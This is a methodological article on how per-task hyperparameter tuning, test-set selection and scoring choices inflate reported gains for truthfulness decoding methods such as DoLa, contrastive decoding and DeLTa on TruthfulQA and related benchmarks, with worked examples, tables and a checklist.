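# Per-task tuning and fixed-configuration evaluation in comparisons of truthfulness decoding methods

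## Decoding methods, their settings and truthfulness benchmarks

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding method turns those probabilities into text. Since 2023, researchers have proposed decoding methods meant to make a model's answers more truthful without retraining it. They usually support a new method by comparing its benchmark scores with those of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Most of the new methods have adjustable settings, called hyperparameters, while greedy decoding has none, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than it looks.

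In an invented example, greedy decoding answers 60% of the questions correctly on each of two benchmarks. A new method has two possible configurations (complete choices of settings), A and B, each suited to a different benchmark.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New method, configuration A | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| New method, configuration B | 56 | 64 | 60 |
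| New method, best configuration for each benchmark | 64 | 64 | 64 |

With per-task tuning, a researcher uses configuration A on the first benchmark and B on the second, and reports a gain of 4 percentage points (pp) on each. Fixed-configuration evaluation tests every benchmark with the same configuration, and would show the same average as greedy decoding. Someone who has to pick one configuration for all tasks would get this average too. Both results are correct, but only a user who knows the task in advance and has questions with known answers to tune on would get the 4 pp gain.

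### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding picks the token x with the highest probability p(x) given the text so far, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Temperature sampling raises each p(x) to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws a token at random from them. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. T is itself a setting, and trying different values takes little effort. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) found that sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at T = 0.3 scored 1.0 percentage points higher than greedy decoding, a difference well within chance.

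Contrastive decoding uses two predictions at each step. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran a large model (in one case OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters) beside a small one from the same family (OPT-125M) and favoured tokens that the large model rated much higher than the small one did. Their reasoning was that the faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small ones, so subtracting the small model's prediction should remove some of the fault. They were after fluent, coherent text; the application to facts came later. In its general form the score is

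$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

for tokens whose strong probability is at least a fraction α of the top token's, and minus infinity for all others. The contrast strength λ sets how heavily the weaker prediction counts. Li and colleagues' formula corresponds to λ = 1.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State, there are three candidate tokens, and α = 0.1. The probabilities are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

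| Token | Strong p | Weak p | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.40 | **−0.51** | 0.22 |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.60 | **1.79** |
| Tacoma | 0.02 | 0.001 | below threshold | below threshold |

When the question asks for Washington state's capital, greedy decoding gives Seattle, which is wrong, and so does contrastive decoding at λ = 0.2. Olympia, the correct answer, overtakes Seattle near λ = 0.25 and is the method's answer at λ = 1. If the question instead asks for the state's largest city and the probabilities stay the same, Seattle is correct and raising λ to 1 makes the answer wrong. The best λ therefore depends on how often the weaker predictor shares the stronger one's mistakes and how often it shares its correct answers, and there is no reason to expect that balance to be the same on any two benchmarks.

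The strong predictor gives Tacoma a probability of 0.02, less than a tenth of Seattle's 0.50, so the threshold excludes it. Without the threshold, Tacoma would have the highest score, 3.00 at λ = 1, only because the weak predictor gives it an even lower probability. Li and colleagues give a real case in which "NetMessage", with a probability of about three in a billion, had a higher contrast than every sensible continuation. The threshold also helps when a token is easy to predict. After "unic", both of their models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so its contrast was close to zero. With α in force, it is the only candidate left, so the method selects it.

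Later methods differ mainly in where the second signal comes from. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the weak prediction from an early layer of the same model. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets it by running the same model with a few layers removed. Both keep α at 0.1, as Li and colleagues did. Activation Decoding and END adjust the token probabilities using entropy computed from the model's inner layers. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

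### What TruthfulQA scores

The evidence for most of these methods comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (2021). Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers, and there are two ways to run the test.

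In the multiple-choice form, the evaluator computes the model's probability for each reference answer separately, given the question. A decoding method enters by changing the token scores that add up to an answer's score. (Chuang and colleagues had to replace the minus infinity in the formula with −1000, since a single token below the threshold would otherwise wreck a whole answer.) Three metrics are in common use:

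- **MC1** is the share of questions on which the one designated best answer scores higher than every false answer.
- **MC2** is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total for all the answers, averaged over questions.
- **MC3** is the share of a question's true answers that score higher than every false one, averaged over questions.

If a model assigns a question's best answer a probability of 0.05, its other true answer 0.01 and its two false answers 0.02 each, the model scores 1 on MC1, 0.6 on MC2 and 0.5 on MC3 for that question.

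Some papers define these metrics differently. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) and *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) describe MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, which would give the example a 1 instead of 0.6. *Quantized but Deceptive* also makes MC3 stricter by requiring every true answer to beat every false one, which lowers the example's score to 0. These definitions may be loose descriptions of the same code, but a reader can't tell from the papers.

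MC1 and MC2 can also move in opposite directions for the same method. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa lowered MC1 from 31.7 to 30.5 but raised MC2 from 49.5 to 62.3. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to MC1 being a winner-takes-all measure and therefore more prone to fluctuation. A small change in one answer's score can switch a question between correct and incorrect.

In the open-ended form, the model writes its own answer, and a judge marks it for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also mark whether the answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. "I have no comment" scores zero on this measure. The figure to look at is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

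How much this matters is plain from Chuang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-33B, where the contrastive decoding row uses LLaMA-7B as the weak model:

| | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |

Contrastive decoding has by far the highest truthfulness score, largely because it led the model to decline to answer. DoLa made the model less truthful than ordinary decoding did, but its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was well above that of ordinary decoding because the model stopped refusing. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain of the answer. Yu and colleagues report that with PruneCD, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often writes this phrase and then adds a short reason,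 and that the judges mark such answers as both truthful and informative. Some of PruneCD's lead on this test therefore comes from a change in how the model refuses.

The combined column also needs checking, because papers may calculate it differently. In the table above, the reported figure for ordinary decoding is 31.7, much lower than the 43.1 obtained by multiplying the first two percentages, as it should be if the judge counts answers that pass both tests. Yu and colleagues use the same heading as Chuang and colleagues, %T\*I, but report the product. For greedy decoding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report 88.86% truthful answers, 42.03% informative answers and a combined figure of 37.34. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative could be anywhere from 30.9% to 42.0%.

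The judge has also changed over the years. Lin and colleagues marked answers by hand and trained a version of GPT-3 to reproduce their marks, which it matched 90–96% of the time. That model is no longer available, and Yu and colleagues use two fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models in its place. Sun scored the same greedy answers with three judge models and got combined scores of 61.1%, 50.6% and 39.4%. Open-ended scores from papers that use different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

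### 817 questions or 790

Some papers report 817 TruthfulQA questions and others 790 because they use different versions of the benchmark. The original has 817. In January 2025 the benchmark's makers released a revision that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) describe it in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* and recommend it over the old multiple choice. According to Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, the current official file holds 790 pairs in 37 categories, because 27 of the original questions have no designated best incorrect answer. *DISCO* (2025) adds that the update fixed typos and dropped outdated questions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for truthful_qa* still lists 817 questions, and both Sun and the evaluation tool documented in EvalScope's *TruthfulQA* use that number.

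TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format was revised because many of the false options were paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out tended to be true. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory use this pattern to reach 79.6% on the old version with the question hidden. Evans, Chua and Lin found that models rank about the same on both versions, and they think older results probably stand. The flaw is even less of a concern for decoding methods, at least when the evaluator scores each answer separately, because the model never sees the other options and so cannot look for the odd one out.

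Even after the revision, surface features of the answers can help identify the correct ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six such features, including length and the number of negations, and it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing any question. The classifier relied mostly on the number of negations. True answers to questions about myths often begin with "no", so a configuration that only makes negative sentences more probable could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without improving its knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues offer a cleaned subset of 476 pairs. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) also updated 238 of the 817 entries in the answer key because correct answers were missing or out of date.

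A score is hard to interpret without the question count, the benchmark version and the metric. For example, random guessing scores 50% on the binary version and far less on MC1.

### The other benchmarks

FACTOR, introduced by Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, is also multiple choice but uses longer texts. Each item pairs a passage with its real next sentence and three false variants, which a language model wrote by making small edits, such as changing the year of a judge's appointment from 1985 to 1987. The model under test is right if it gives the real sentence the highest average log-probability per token. The benchmark has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert question answering.

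TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain questions with short factual answers. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia collections, and those in Natural Questions were typed into Google by users. For both, papers report exact match (the answer agrees with a reference answer) and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated reasoning steps to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, with 1,319 in the test set. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, the model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the score is the percentage of correct final answers.

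| Benchmark | Effect of declining to answer | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | Truthful, but not informative | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Not possible | Preference for true over common false answers |
| FACTOR | Not possible | Preference for true over altered sentences |
| TriviaQA, Natural Questions | Wrong | Factual recall |
| StrategyQA | Wrong | Reasoning over known facts |
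| GSM8K | Wrong | Arithmetic reasoning |

Only the first row measures truthfulness as Lin and colleagues intended it, where declining to answer is better than answering falsely. TruthfulQA's multiple choice and FACTOR come close, since both set true statements against false ones. On TriviaQA, "I don't know" scores the same as a confident wrong answer. GSM8K has little to do with truthfulness and is included in these comparisons mostly to check that a method does not harm performance elsewhere. A configuration that makes a model more cautious can therefore raise the score in one row and lower it in another, independently of any luck in the tuning.

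### Choosing settings without touching the test

The test set is the set of questions on which a paper reports its scores. A validation set is a separate set, also with known answers, on which the experimenter tries out configurations and picks one. The two have to be separate because the configuration that scores highest on the questions used to choose it usually does so partly by chance.

When a benchmark has no validation set, the usual substitute is two-fold validation. Researchers split the benchmark into halves, choose the best configuration on the first half and score it on the second, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every question is scored with a configuration chosen without it. Chuang and colleagues did this for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task and for FACTOR, where the news and Wikipedia items served as the two halves. For GSM8K they set aside a random tenth of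 the training questions, and they used the same sample to choose the configuration for StrategyQA. Two-fold validation prevents a configuration from being selected because it happens to suit the questions it is scored on, but it is still per-task tuning because the configuration is fitted to the benchmark that both halves come from.

Some benchmarks make it easy to tune and test on different questions. TriviaQA has more than 650,000 question-answer-evidence triples, according to *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), so nobody needs to tune on the questions they score. TruthfulQA has no training questions. Lin and colleagues intended all 817 of its questions as a test set and did not tune their own baselines' prompts or hyperparameters on any of them. A researcher whose method needs a value for λ therefore has no official questions to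 tune it on except the test questions. Hugging Face's copy puts every question in a single split named "validation", so researchers who tuned on the test questions can accurately report that they tuned on the validation set.

It is hard to tell from the PruneCD paper whether its tuning and test questions overlap. Yu and colleagues chose which layers to remove by MC1 score on what they call the validation set of TruthfulQA. Their reported scores cover all 790 questions; for example, greedy decoding's MC1 score of 38.61% is 305 out of 790. Unless the validation questions came from outside those 790, the layers were chosen using some of the test questions.

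Alternatively, researchers can make their own split, as *DISCO* does with 376 questions for training, 171 for validation and 243 for testing. The smaller test set makes the score less precise, because one answer out of 243 changes it by 0.4 pp.

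## Listing every setting that changes from task to task

A researcher who wants to hold a configuration fixed across benchmarks first has to know every setting it includes. Authors usually name one or two hyperparameters and explain how they chose them. Other settings that differ between benchmarks appear in appendices or in the code, and some of these affect the score more than the named hyperparameters do. DoLa is a good case to practise on because Chuang and colleagues documented it in unusual detail, and later authors copied much of its set-up, including its task-specific choices.

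### How DoLa picks a token

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes the text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B). After the last one, a component called the vocabulary head turns the result into a probability for every token. DoLa applies the same head to earlier layers as well, which gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. Each new token takes four steps:

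1. Compute the final layer's distribution, $q_N$, and an early distribution, $q_j$, for every layer $j$ in the chosen layer bucket.
2. Find the layer $M$ in the bucket whose distribution has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the final one.
3. Discard every token below the α threshold (0.1), judged by the final layer's probabilities.
4. Score each remaining token by $\log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x)$ and take the highest.

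The JSD compares two distributions with their average, $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_N(x)\log\frac{q_N(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q_j(x)\log\frac{q_j(x)}{m(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and log 2 when they have no token in common. Step 4 is the contrastive decoding formula with λ fixed at 1, so DoLa has no contrast strength to tune.

Suppose again that the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State, and that the final layer gives Seattle, Olympia and Tacoma probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The early-layer values below are invented.

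| Layer | Bucket | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma | JSD from final layer | Top token after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.064** | Seattle |
| 8 | Low | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.021 | Olympia |
| 16 | High | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.065** | Olympia |
| 24 | High | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.006 | Olympia |

With the low bucket, DoLa subtracts layer 0 and answers Seattle. With the high bucket, it subtracts layer 16 and correctly answers Olympia.

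The idea came from watching LLaMA-7B's predictions change from layer to layer. The prediction was often still changing in the last few layers when the next token was part of a name or a date, but it had settled by the middle layers for words like "was" or words copied from the question. Chuang and colleagues checked this on a dataset with labelled names. The prediction from layer 0, the word embedding, differed most from the final layer's for 76% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of name tokens. They hoped that the layer just before a late change would give a plausible but less factual prediction, which DoLa could subtract.

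### What differed between benchmarks

Chuang and colleagues split LLaMA-7B and 13B into two buckets, 33B into three and 65B into four. They tested on the benchmarks described above and on Vicuna QA, a set of 80 chatbot questions with GPT-4 as the judge. Going through the paper and its appendices gives this inventory:

| | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open-ended | FACTOR | StrategyQA, GSM8K | Vicuna QA |
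|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer bucket | Highest | Highest | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Basis for that choice | Two-fold validation on MC3 | Copied from multiple choice | Two-fold validation | GSM8K training questions | Copied from GSM8K |
| Final softmax | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Score of excluded tokens | −1000 | −∞ | −1000 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Repetition penalty | None | 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
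| Choice of token | None needed | Greedy | None needed | Greedy | Sampling at T = 0.7 |

The highest bucket starts at layer 16 in LLaMA-7B and at layer 60 in LLaMA-65B. The lowest bucket covers layers 0–15 in LLaMA-7B and 0–19 in the larger models. The same bucket was selected in both folds of each two-fold validation, so every model has only two layer choices, one for TruthfulQA and one for all other tasks.

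Some of these differences are harmless. A multiple-choice test generates no text, so it has no use for a repetition penalty. The bucket and the softmax are real choices, and they stand behind these results (ordinary decoding first, then DoLa):

| | TruthfulQA MC2 | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
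| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains on TruthfulQA are far larger than those anywhere else, and TruthfulQA is also the benchmark with the most special treatment.

### How much depends on the bucket

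Chuang and colleagues attribute the split to answer length. TruthfulQA's answers are short and most of their tokens express factual information, so a contrast with late layers, where factual predictions are still changing, suits them. FACTOR's longer sentences contain many tokens that express no factual information, which a contrast with early layers disrupts less. They take the results on StrategyQA and GSM8K as a sign that early layers suit reasoning too. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after using validation to choose the buckets.

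They also ran TruthfulQA with two alternatives that need no choice of bucket. One always subtracts layer 0, and the other lets DoLa choose among all the even-numbered early layers. These are the MC3 scores:

| | Ordinary decoding | Layer 0 only | All layers | Chosen bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 19.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.2 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 34.0 |
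| LLaMA-65B | 22.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 34.3 |

Using layer 0 alone gives 67–84% of the gain on MC3 and 88–94% on MC2. Using the bucket adds another 2.0 to 4.6 pp on MC3. So most of DoLa's improvement on multiple-choice TruthfulQA would remain if the layer were fixed. The large gain from layer 0 also fits poorly with the account of why DoLa works. In LLaMA, the prediction from layer 0 depends only on the latest token, so it can't contain a half-formed guess about the answer.

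On FACTOR, picking a layer at random lowered the scores of the three larger models by 1.5 to 7.8 percentage points compared with ordinary decoding, but slightly raised LLaMA-7B's score.

DoLa-static is a simpler variant that subtracts the same layer at every step. Finding that layer takes one validation run per candidate, or 16 to 40 runs, compared with 2 to 4 for DoLa's buckets. Chuang and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-7B on two random samples of GSM8K's training questions, each a tenth of the set. Layer 10 was best on one sample and layer 2 on the other, and using layer 10 on the second sample lowered the score. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the disagreement must be due to chance rather than sensitivity to the data distribution, as Chuang and colleagues concluded. Each sample has about 750 questions, and at an accuracy near 10% the standard error (the typical size of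 a chance deviation) is about 1.1 percentage points, which is enough to reorder layers with similar scores.

When its layer was chosen by validation, DoLa-static scored higher than DoLa in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR, but lower in seven of eight on StrategyQA and GSM8K. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, its MC3 was 40.0, compared with 32.1 for DoLa. With LLaMA-65B, the chosen layer was 36 on one validation half and 72 on the other, and DoLa-static's MC1 was lower than that of ordinary decoding.

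Chuang and colleagues made DoLa their main method even though DoLa-static often scored higher. They argued that searching over two to four buckets takes little compute and depends less on having validation questions from the same task, which a user may not have. These are good reasons for a small search and even better reasons for using a single bucket, which they tested only on TruthfulQA.

### A scoring choice worth half the gain

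DoLa's formula ends with a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. The softmax doesn't affect greedy decoding, because it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, but it can affect multiple-choice results, because the evaluator adds up token scores over a whole answer and the softmax shifts the scores by a different amount at each token. Chuang and colleagues noticed that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores were higher without the softmax, so they left it out there. They saw no such effect on other datasets and kept it everywhere else.

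| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Leaving out the softmax accounts for exactly half of the 23.2 percentage points that DoLa adds to MC2. The scores with and without it cover the same questions as the paper's main results, so the choice was made on the test set. Ordinary decoding can't gain from an equivalent choice, because applying a softmax to log-probabilities returns the original probabilities.

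Without the softmax, MC2 is also no longer a share of probability, because a sum of unnormalised differences isn't the logarithm of any probability. MC1, which depends only on the ranking, rose by just 0.3 pp. The fairer MC2 figure for DoLa on LLaMA-7B in a fixed-configuration comparison is 52.2.

### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The usual version divides positive scores by a number θ and multiplies negative scores by it, so θ = 1 means no penalty. Chuang and colleagues added the penalty because DoLa tended to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning. They tried several values of θ on StrategyQA and GSM8K and found that the penalty helped DoLa but hurt ordinary decoding.

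No single value of θ is therefore fair to both methods, because θ = 1.2 handicaps the baseline and using no penalty handicaps DoLa. Giving each method its better value is defensible, but that compares ordinary decoding with DoLa plus a penalty. Chuang and colleagues give θ = 1.2 in their set-up but don't make clear whether it also applies to the baseline scores.

The same θ can also affect DoLa and ordinary decoding very differently. Hugging Face's code for DoLa applies the penalty to the scores left after subtraction, which tend to be small. Ordinary decoding applies it to the model's raw scores, which can be much larger. A raw score of 18 would drop to 15, making the token about 20 times less likely relative to its rivals. A contrast score of 1.5 would drop to 1.25, making the token only about 1.3 times less likely. The penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, and on GSM8K those include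 digits that a calculation may need to repeat. This may be why a value that suits DoLa hurts the baseline.

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) followed much of DoLa's set-up and used a penalty of 1.0 for the model's raw output and 1.2 for every other method. DeLTa extrapolates instead of subtracting. For each token, it fits a straight line to the raw scores from the last few layers and reads off its value at the final layer or half a layer beyond. The researchers chose the line's starting point from six options and the reading point from two, separately for each model and benchmark.

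Their baselines include one called "filter", which applies only the threshold α to the raw output. In five of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, DeLTa's score is identical to the filter's:

| | Raw output (penalty 1.0) | Filter (penalty 1.2) | DeLTa (penalty 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 11.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
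| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 14.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

The chosen settings explain why. In all five cases the line starts at the next-to-last layer, and He and colleagues read it at the final one. A line through two points passes through both, so the "predicted" score is the final layer's own score, and with these tuned settings DeLTa's line changes nothing. DeLTa's largest reported gains on TriviaQA (5.0 pp) and Natural Questions (2.4 pp) both come from this table, so the threshold, the penalty or both produced them. With greedy decoding the threshold alone would have no effect, because the top token always passes it. But He and colleagues report a temperature of 0.9, at which the threshold removes unlikely tokens that sampling would sometimes draw.

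DeLTa beats the filter on StrategyQA for all three models, by 2.8 to 6.1 pp, and a mismatched penalty can't explain that because both used a penalty of 1.2. Without the filter results, readers could compare DeLTa only with the raw output, so they couldn't tell these cases apart and would credit DeLTa with all of them.

### Does the advice on layers carry over?

Hugging Face's DoLa code has two named layer options, "low" and "high". An older version of Hugging Face's *Generation strategies* recommended high layers for short-answer tasks like TruthfulQA and low layers for GSM8K, StrategyQA, FACTOR and Vicuna QA, the same division that Chuang and colleagues used. Hugging Face has since moved DoLa out of the main library. The version 5.4 edition of *Generation strategies* has no section on it, and Hugging Face's *Generation*, for version 5.11, doesn't list it among the built-in methods. The code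 is now in a separate repository, where Hugging Face still gives the same task-by-task advice and recommends a repetition penalty of 1.2.

The documentation's advice on which layers to use is much less reliable for newer models. He et al. ran DoLa with both halves of the layers on every benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two halves differed by only 0.3 pp on open-ended TruthfulQA and 0.2 pp on GSM8K. The choice mattered much more for Qwen2.5-7B, and the high layers were worse even on TruthfulQA, where the documentation recommends them. Their combined score was 55.0, against 62.9 for the low layers and 64.1 for the raw output, so following the documentation would have lowered the score by 9 pp relative to the raw output.

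Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, repeated DoLa's bucket selection on ten models. Validation picked high layers for TruthfulQA and low layers for FACTOR in five of them, four of which were the original LLaMA models. Four others used the same bucket for both benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B used the reverse of the recommended buckets, low for TruthfulQA and high for FACTOR. The two halves were so close in He and colleagues' results for that model that this reversal, or any other recommendation for it, could easily be due to chance.

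Sakai and colleagues propose changing how DoLa picks a layer within the bucket. Attention is how a model weights earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and each layer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. Sakai and colleagues average the heads and try three rules: pick the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, the layer with the most spread-out attention, or the layer with the most concentrated attention. The last rule raised LLaMA-7B's MC3 on TruthfulQA from DoLa's 30.5 to 36.5. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all three rules scored within 0.2 pp of DoLa on every TruthfulQA metric.

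This method automates a step that DoLa had already automated. The bucket still needs validation for each model and benchmark, which Sakai and colleagues list as a limitation. The method also adds two choices. One is the rule, because the best rule varies by model. The other is which heads to use. Using only head 6 of LLaMA-7B's 32 heads raised MC3 to 38.4, but when Sakai and colleagues ranked the heads on five random sets of 100 TruthfulQA questions, head 6 came first in only three.

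### The same method in different code

Sakai and colleagues report DoLa scores for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA of 34.6 for MC1, 56.5 for MC2 and 30.5 for MC3. Chuang and colleagues reported 32.2, 63.8 and 32.1 for the same model and bucket. The two groups' baselines agree to within 1.4 pp on every metric, so the 7.3 pp gap in MC2 must come mostly from differences in how they implemented DoLa or scored its answers. On Gemma-2-2B, Sakai and colleagues report that DoLa lowers MC2 from 42.6 to 3.0 but raises MC1 and MC3. A method that ranks true answers higher shouldn't reduce their share of the probability to almost nothing, so the most likely cause is a numerical error in the scoring.

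Code can also depart from the published formula. Two details in Hugging Face's version affect which layer DoLa subtracts:

- The code measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the average to each layer's distribution. The result has no upper limit, unlike the JSD, and can rank the layers differently.
- When several prompts run together in a batch, the code averages their divergences and uses one layer for the whole batch. An answer can therefore depend on which other questions happen to be in the batch. A batch size of one avoids this.

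### A checklist

This list can be used as a table with a column for each benchmark and a row for each setting, filled in once for the new method and once for the baseline. A setting whose value differs between benchmarks is part of the tuning, whether or not the authors call it a hyperparameter. If a paper doesn't give a value, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess at the default.

| Item | What to record | Easy to miss |
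|---|---|---|
| Layers | The candidate range, the rule for choosing within it, and whether layer 0 counts | Hugging Face's code skips layer 0 in models that share weights between the embedding and the vocabulary head |
| Strengths | λ or its equivalent, and which weak model supplies the contrast | On GSM8K, different weak models moved LLaMA-33B's contrastive decoding score between 27.1 and 34.9, with ordinary decoding at 33.8 (Chuang and colleagues) |
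| Thresholds | α, and the score given to excluded tokens | Hugging Face's DoLa code fixes α at 0.1 and offers no option to change it |
| Penalties | The repetition penalty for every method, including the baseline | Whether it acts on raw scores or on scores after subtraction |
| Prompts | The wording, and the number of worked examples | An instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure |
| Output length | The maximum number of new tokens, and any stopping rule | Hugging Face's default of 20 tokens can cut off a chain of reasoning before the answer |
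| Scoring formula | The metric's exact definition, and any softmax or averaging over tokens | He and colleagues define their combined TruthfulQA score as a product, but report 40.9 for Mistral-7B with the filter, where the product is 48.2 |
| Implementation | The library and version, batch size, numerical precision, and greedy decoding or sampling | Sakai and colleagues ran the two largest LLaMA models in 8-bit precision and the others in their native precision |

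## How choosing the best setting for each task raises a score

A list of the settings that vary between benchmarks shows where a method could adapt, but not how much this raised its score. Part of the gain follows from arithmetic. In a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each benchmark, the average of the highest scores in each column is always at least as high as the average of any single row.

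### Why tuning can't lower the score

Let $s(c,t)$ be the score of configuration $c$ on task $t$, with $T$ tasks. The per-task tuned score is the mean over tasks of the highest score any configuration reaches on each task. The fixed score is the highest mean that any single configuration reaches across all tasks.

$$S_{\text{tuned}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max_{c}\, s(c,t) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{c}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} s(c,t)$$

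The configuration with the highest mean, $c^*$, is one of the candidates for the maximum on every task, so $s(c^*,t) \le \max_c s(c,t)$. Averaging both sides over the tasks gives $S_{\text{fixed}} \le S_{\text{tuned}}$.

The tuned score and the fixed-configuration score are equal only when one configuration is best, or tied for best, on every task. A method with only one configuration, such as greedy decoding, therefore gets the same score under either protocol. For any other method, adding a configuration can raise the tuned score but never lower it, however poor the configuration is. The tuned score would be at least as high as the fixed score even in a table of random numbers, so a gap between them is not in itself evidence that different tasks need different settings.

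### Selection optimism and adaptation gain

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Write $\mu(c,t)$ for the true score, meaning the score on an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind, and $s(c,t)$ for the observed one. Let $c_t$ be the configuration that a researcher picks for task $t$, and $c_0$ the single configuration with the best true average. The reported tuned score then exceeds the true score of $c_0$ by

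$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big[s(c_t,t)-\mu(c_t,t)\big]}_{\text{selection optimism}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big[\mu(c_t,t)-\mu(c_0,t)\big]}_{\text{adaptation gain}}$$

Selection optimism comes from picking results that were partly lucky, and it disappears on new questions. Adaptation gain is real, but only someone who uses a separate configuration for each task gets it. It can be negative when one configuration is best on every task by a small margin, because a researcher who tunes on few questions will sometimes pick a worse one.

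Suppose a paper reports 68 for a new method and 64 for greedy decoding. On new questions from the same tasks, the chosen configurations average 66, and the best single configuration averages 65. Of the 4 percentage point lead, 2 are selection optimism, 1 is adaptation gain, and 1 is left for a user who sets the method once and leaves it alone. (Greedy decoding is assumed to score 64 on the new questions too.)

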